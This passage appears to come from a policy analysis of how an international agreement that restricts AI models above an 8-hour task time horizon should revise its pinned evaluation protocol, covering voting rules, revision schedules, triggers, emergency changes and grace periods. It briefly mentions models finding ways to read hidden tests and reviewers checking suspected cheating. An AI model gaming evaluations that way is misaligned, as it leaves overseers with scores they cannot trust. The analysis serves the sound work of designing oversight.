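But a state that wanted tighter restrictions could now block the revision and wait for the cut-off to fall, so delay would benefit that side instead of the other. The lower cut-off might still encourage compromise if neither side were sure how fast tooling was improving, since each would risk ending up with the wrong limit.

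### Qualified majority

Under a two-thirds rule, the two host states need two allies to block the change. They may find allies among states that buy their companies' services or want their investment. Still, this is harder than blocking the change alone, and they will have to give reasons that persuade others.

The other seven states might choose an unreasonably demanding test, because their own companies won't have to pay for it. For example, they might adopt a scaffold built specifically for the tasks, or a token budget far beyond what anyone would use in practice. The host states could then leave the agreement, and its restrictions would no longer cover the models that matter most.

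The Montreal Protocol's separate majorities prevent either group from outvoting the other, but they work less well when one group is very small. If there are only two host states, a majority of that group requires both, so each has a veto again. In a group of five, it would take three states to block a decision. The parties should therefore count the likely members of each group before copying this rule.

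### A technical body that decides alone

A technical body could revise the protocol without waiting for diplomats, and neither host state could block a revision. It would also have the expertise to tell a sound objection from a delaying tactic.

Expertise may be hard to find outside the AI companies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter wrote that nobody in the AI Office was responsible for following frontier developments and working out how they affected the office's work. They wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they urged the Commission to pay and recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which had hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A body that recruits from those companies needs rules on shares and recent contracts, as ARC Prize and the Commission have, but rules that are too strict could exclude most of the people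 who know how to build a good scaffold.

Even honest experts would make decisions with large political effects. The choice of calculation alone could put METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 above or below 8 hours. A state would probably not let a body it couldn't overrule make that choice, especially if a rival state had helped appoint the body's staff.

### Changes that stand unless states object

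The parties could let a technical body propose revisions that take effect unless states object. This keeps a political check but makes it harder for states to block a change by doing nothing. How well this works depends largely on what effect an objection has.

If a single objection triggers a two-thirds vote, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, supporters of the change again have to gather the votes. A host state would lose little by objecting every time, so the procedure would work like an ordinary two-thirds rule with an extra delay, except for minor changes that no state opposes. When the Convention's members first tried to update its chemical lists, in 2019, a state objected.

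If the change stands unless a majority objects, its opponents have to persuade enough states to object. If five of the nine states supported the new scaffold and four opposed it, the change would fail under the two-thirds vote but survive under the majority-objection rule. The EU's procedure for delegated acts similarly puts the burden on opponents.

For the 8-hour agreement, the majority-objection rule seems the best protection against a developer that wants to keep a weak test. Host states would accept the rule only if the technical body had a narrow remit. The body could revise the scaffold, tools, token budget and grading, but only the parties could change the 8-hour threshold or the restrictions that follow from it.

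This division can't be complete, since a stronger scaffold also makes the same threshold stricter in practice. The agreement could further limit the body's discretion by borrowing the two minimum requirements in Appendix 3.2. A new scaffold would have to match both how people who might misuse the models would likely elicit their capabilities and how ordinary customers use them. The parties would have to approve anything more elaborate, such as a scaffold with advice about the test tasks.

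If states know how each company's newest model scores with a proposed scaffold, they will tend to vote for the result they want. The technical body should therefore compare scaffolds on open-weight and older commercial models from several companies, and let the period for objections end before anyone tests models near the threshold. A developer can still run a published scaffold privately and tell its government the result.

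A different group should then repeat part of the comparison, because a mistake in the scaffold's settings could make a good revision look bad. ARC Prize's panel reviews policy but doesn't check results, and the parties would need both. They could have a laboratory in each host state run the same open-weight models and compare the records.

Under any voting rule, a host state can in practice still refuse testers access to a model. The European Commission can demand a model's weights and fine a developer that refuses, but an international body would depend on each state to make its companies cooperate. The agreement therefore has to specify what happens when testers can't run the revised protocol on a model. If the old score stayed in force, a state that lost the vote could protect its developer by keeping the testers out. Treating the model as over the threshold until the developer grants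 access would remove that advantage.

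## How often should the protocol be revised, and when do changes take effect?

A state that can't block a new version still benefits from each month before it takes effect, so the agreement has to set the timing of revisions as well as the voting rules. It can schedule regular revisions, name events that trigger a revision, or allow emergency changes that take effect immediately. Most existing arrangements combine at least two of these.

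### Intervals tied to elicitation progress

Two AI companies once timed their tests by progress in elicitation. One was Anthropic. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a framework for handling catastrophic risks, called for a comprehensive assessment when "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms, had risen fourfold since the last model assessed. It also called for one when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it couldn't measure how much those methods had improved. The rule covered existing models too, so an unaltered model could become due for a new test.

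Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. It reported that it finished one round three days late and that the delay improved its elicitation. Some of its tests still lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or choosing the best of several answers.

In an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, which set no firm deadline. An Anthropic employee questioned that reading but acknowledged significant under-elicitation, and considered the risk low because the models were still far from the thresholds. A commenter in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* thought six months was acceptable for now, but too long once models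 were close to dangerous. Under the 8-hour agreement, a model that scores 1 hour could similarly wait longer for its next test than one that scores 6 hours.

Google DeepMind wrote in its May 2024 framework that it was "aiming to" evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to set its warning levels low enough to cover the gap between evaluations.

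Both companies have since changed their approach. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July requires the company to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy no longer sets an interval based on elicitation progress.

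Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) keeps the early-warning tests and describes a broader risk assessment. It ties this assessment to the first release of a new frontier model outside the company, and to later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. If outsiders ran an unchanged model with a better scaffold, that wouldn't clearly meet either condition.

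### Dates and events in the EU Code

Under the EU Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, a developer that signs must review its safety framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

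The developer must also update the report whenever something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples in the text published by the European Commission include more computing power at inference, new tools, and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A much better public scaffold could therefore require a new assessment of a model that its developer hasn't changed. The developer must state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case. When one of them occurs, it must respond within a "reasonable amount of time", with no fixed number of days. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

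The experts who led the drafting also recommended reviewing the Code's safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, so that developers could plan ahead. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in very rare and exceptional cases. The AI Office would issue guidance continuously.

A two-year review cycle suits the Code better than it would suit a pinned protocol. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so developers have to improve their methods between reviews. A pinned scaffold wouldn't improve, so if better tooling doubles the horizon every 12 months, its scores would fall behind by a further factor of four in two years. Guidance couldn't prevent this, because telling developers to use a different scaffold would itself be a revision.

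### Practice at ARC Prize and METR

ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year because the risk of leaks grows with each test. It has also made changes between releases, revising the scoring rule for ARC-AGI-3 about a month after launch and adding a second scaffold about five months later.

METR updates its time horizons "periodically" and doesn't promise to test every model. It released the first version in March 2025 and the second ten months later. In May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, but it kept using those tasks. A research group can wait until it has good replacement tasks, but parties to an agreement might have to make decisions before then.

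### The treaty timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a time limit for each step of its simplified procedure.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Head of the treaty organization evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receiving it |
| Executive Council sends members its recommendation | 90 days from receipt of the proposal, including the 60 days above |
| Members may object | 90 days from receiving the recommendation |
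| Change takes effect | 180 days after members receive notice of its approval, unless the Council or Conference sets another period |

The process takes 360 days if nobody objects and every step takes the full time. If anyone objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, which usually meets once a year. The nerve-agent additions that the Council recommended in January 2019 took effect in June 2020, about 17 months later.

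If an AI agreement copied the 360-day timetable, the techniques in a new version would already be about 12 months old when it took effect. With D at 12 months in the formula for underestimates, scores would be too low by a factor of 2 on the first day. The real lag would be longer, because someone has to choose and test a scaffold before proposing it. Three months of preparation would raise the first-day factor to 2.4.

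Half of the 360 days come after approval. Governments may need that long to change permits and customs rules for a chemical, but testers can install a new scaffold in a day. If the parties allowed 30 days each for evaluation, objections and notice, the procedure would take 90 days and, without preparation time, the first-day factor would be 1.2.

### Triggers for a revision

A workable trigger for revising the protocol needs a number and a deadline, because the parties are likely to disagree about when it is "outdated." For example, the technical body might have to propose a new version within 60 days once an outside scaffold produces horizons at least 1.5 times as long as the reference scaffold's for two of four model families. Requiring two families prevents a product tuned for one company's models from triggering a revision by itself.

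The margin affects how often chance alone triggers a revision. Suppose each comparison is as imprecise as in the earlier example, where a ratio of 1 had an interval from 0.58 to 1.71, and the errors for the four families are independent. A rival that is truly no better would then trigger a revision about 19% of the time with a margin of 1.25 and about 3% of the time with a margin of 1.5. A rival that truly doubled the horizon would meet the 1.5 margin about 99% of the time, but one that raised it by exactly half would do so only about 69% of the time.

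False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because all four comparisons use the same tasks. The chance of a false alarm also grows as testers try more rivals. If they tried ten useless rivals in separate comparisons, they would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm at the 1.5 margin. The technical body should therefore repeat the comparison before it proposes a revision.

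A scaffold that helps only one company's models wouldn't meet this trigger, even if it moved one of them from 6 hours to 10. The parties could use the better scaffold to retest that company's models near the threshold, without changing the protocol for everyone.

A second trigger is a task set that has become too easy. For example, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's adapter left little room to measure a better model. The 8-hour agreement can tolerate some saturation, because a model with a 16-hour horizon faces the same restrictions as one with a 30-hour horizon. It mainly needs enough tasks around 8 hours to distinguish a 6-hour model from a 10-hour one. The parties could trigger a revision when the number of sound, unleaked tasks between 4 and 16 hours falls below a minimum.

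If the parties also want to measure the strongest models, they have to start building longer tasks early. Suppose the best horizon doubles every 4.2 months, the rate AISI derived from METR's results, and a new suite takes six months to build. To finish before the best horizon reaches 16 hours, testers would have to start when it is about 6 hours.

Leaked tasks can justify a revision too. ARC Prize monitors the gap between scores on public and semi-private games, since a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private games have leaked. This works only if the maintainers know how large the gap would be without a leak, but ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder.

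All these triggers depend on someone looking for the problem, and a party that prefers the old protocol may underfund the search. A fixed date protects against this because nobody has to prove that the protocol is outdated. The Code's rule of 12 months or reasonable grounds, whichever comes first, seems a good model. With annual revisions, techniques that are three months old at adoption, and D equal to 12 months, the underestimate would grow from a factor of 1.2 at adoption to 2.4 by the next revision. If tooling improved faster, a trigger could bring that revision forward.

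### Emergency changes

An emergency change is most clearly justified when a protocol can no longer produce a valid result. This can happen if a company closes the interface the scaffold uses, someone publishes the private tasks, or models find a way to read the hidden tests. Waiting 90 days for the ordinary procedure would leave scores missing or meaningless in the meantime.

A sudden improvement in elicitation is harder to classify. When much larger token budgets began to improve results on AISI's cyber tasks in November 2025, parties that had just completed an annual revision would have waited almost a year for the next one, and even a 90-day procedure would have meant a long delay. But if the technical body could raise the token budget immediately after such a jump, it could bring new models under restriction without giving states notice or a chance to object.

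The parties could set separate rules for repairs and for stricter tests. The technical body could replace a broken interface or leaked tasks at once, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless it passed the ordinary procedure. If the body found a large gain from a bigger budget or a new scaffold, it could immediately order extra tests of models near the threshold, but the results wouldn't lead to restrictions until the new version had passed. This would leave some risk in place for up to 90 days, but host states would have less reason to fear that the emergency power would become the normal way to revise the protocol.

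### Costs of frequent revision

METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's horizon. The runs could finish in about a day, but the full process typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspected cheating. At that rate, remeasuring the 14 models in Time Horizon 1.1 one after another would take 14 to 28 weeks. If the protocol were revised every six months, testers might spend most of their time remeasuring old models. They could run several models at once, but reviewers would have just as much to check.

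Computing costs can also be high. ARC Prize's 12 published semi-private runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,500 in total. To save money, an agreement could require fewer settings and limit reruns to models that people still use and that score close enough to the threshold that the new version could move them across it.

Frequent changes make it hard for developers to plan. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Many of the changes were small, but it revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, when it wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company can revise its own policy as it learns, but if an international agreement changed as often, a developer could begin a long training run without knowing which rule would apply to the finished model.

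Each revision also gives developers and states another chance to lobby. Revising every six months instead of every two years means four times as many rounds of negotiation, and a state with few experts may struggle to follow them all. But less is at stake in each round. With D at 12 months, better tooling raises horizons by a factor of about 1.4 in six months, compared with 4 in two years, so a developer has less to gain from delaying any one revision.

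Anthropic decided in 2024 that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The parties would have the same problem if every correction to a task needed a vote. They could let the technical body make small corrections as faults appear and save larger changes for the annual revision.

### From the old version to the new one

Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, so it may give no notice. METR reran older models before it announced Time Horizon 1.1, and the new version became current when it was published. Neither organization was changing a rule that bound anyone else. Developers bound by an agreement need some notice, and testers need time to find faults in the new version before its scores have legal effect.

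A possible timetable for version 3 of the imaginary protocol follows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Technical body publishes the proposed code and its comparison with version 2 |
| 30 | Period for objections ends; if the proposal stands, the technical body freezes the code and testers begin running both versions |
| 90 | Version 3 decides all new cases, using the threshold the parties have confirmed |
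| 180 | Clearances under version 2 end, unless the model has passed version 3 |

From day 30 to day 90, testers publish both scores, but decisions still rely on the version 2 score. This gives testers time to rescore older models and lets developers report errors. If testers find a fault that changes scores, the technical body can postpone the day 90 switch until it has corrected the fault. The total delay is limited so that disputes can't keep version 2 in force indefinitely.

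The overlap also gives some developers a reason to hurry. A developer whose model scores 6 hours under version 2 and 9 under version 3 will want a version 2 clearance before day 90. That clearance would last only a few months, because every version 2 clearance ends by day 180. But the expiry doesn't help if the developer publishes the model's weights while the clearance is valid, so the parties could require models intended for open release to pass both versions from day 0.

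Once the new scaffold is published on day 0, anyone can use it with existing models. If the technical body has built a better scaffold than the public had, publishing it makes those models more capable in practice. A six-month gap between approval and effect, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, would give users even more time to exploit the new scaffold. The parties could reduce this risk by choosing scaffolds that are already public.

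### A model cleared at 5 hours that later scores 10

Suppose a developer releases a model that scored 5 hours under version 2, and the same model scores 10 hours under version 3. Penalizing the developer for the original release would be unfair, since it followed the rules at the time, unless it knew about the better scaffold used in version 3 and hid it. The parties still have to decide what happens to the model now.

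They could leave the old finding in place. Developers and their customers could then rely on a clearance, and host states would have less reason to oppose revisions, since a new version couldn't affect products already on sale. But a competitor's new model with the same 10-hour score would face restrictions, while anyone could get the same ability from the older one. Developers would also have a strong reason to get models cleared before each revision, and the new version would achieve less the longer people kept using those models.

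Immediate restrictions would avoid this. The agreement restricts 8-hour models because of what people can do with them, and people can already do the same things with this model. The EU Code comes close to this position. Under the Code, a developer may continue to offer a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and otherwise must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Code contains no exception for a model that passed an earlier assessment.

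However, the new score may be wrong. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 under Time Horizon 1.1 runs from about 0.53 to 2.3 times the central estimate. With the same relative uncertainty, a score of 10 hours would have an interval from about 5.3 to 23 hours, which includes values below the threshold. A sudden withdrawal could also disrupt hospitals or companies that had built the model into their work, and that damage would be hard to undo if a second test gave 7 hours.

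A retest and a grace period reduce both problems. Another laboratory could repeat the test within 30 days, and the parties could agree beforehand to combine the two results so that neither could choose the score it preferred. If the combined score was still 8 hours or more, the developer would have another 60 days to put the restrictions in place and help customers move to a different model.

Under the agreement, the developer would also have to reduce the risk during those 90 days. It could lower customers' token limits, watch for dangerous use, and keep the weights private. If testers found evidence that someone was already using the model for serious harm, the parties could end the grace period early. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic similarly promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the interim if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could introduce immediately.

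For a model offered through an API, the retest seems the best of the three choices, because the developer can tighten access in stages and reverse the restrictions if the score was wrong. The length of the grace period is a matter of judgment, and none has been tested under an existing agreement.

None of the three choices works well for a model with public weights. The parties can tell the developer to stop distributing it and hosting companies to stop running it, but they can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. They therefore have to make the main decision before release, by estimating how far later tooling will raise the model's horizon. With D at 12 months, a 5-hour model would reach 8 hours in about eight months and 10 hours in a year. A model would have to score below 2 hours at release to stay below 8 for two years.

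That margin could block many models that would never reach 8 hours. It might still be too small, because outsiders can also train a public model further. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic took into account that someone might steal or modify a model in the months after a test, but said the effects were very difficult to estimate.

A mistaken release can also weaken the case for restricting other models. The EU Code's security commitment does not apply to any model less capable than one with public weights, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. If the 10-hour model were public, developers of closed models that score 8 or 9 hours could argue that restricting them no longer achieved much.
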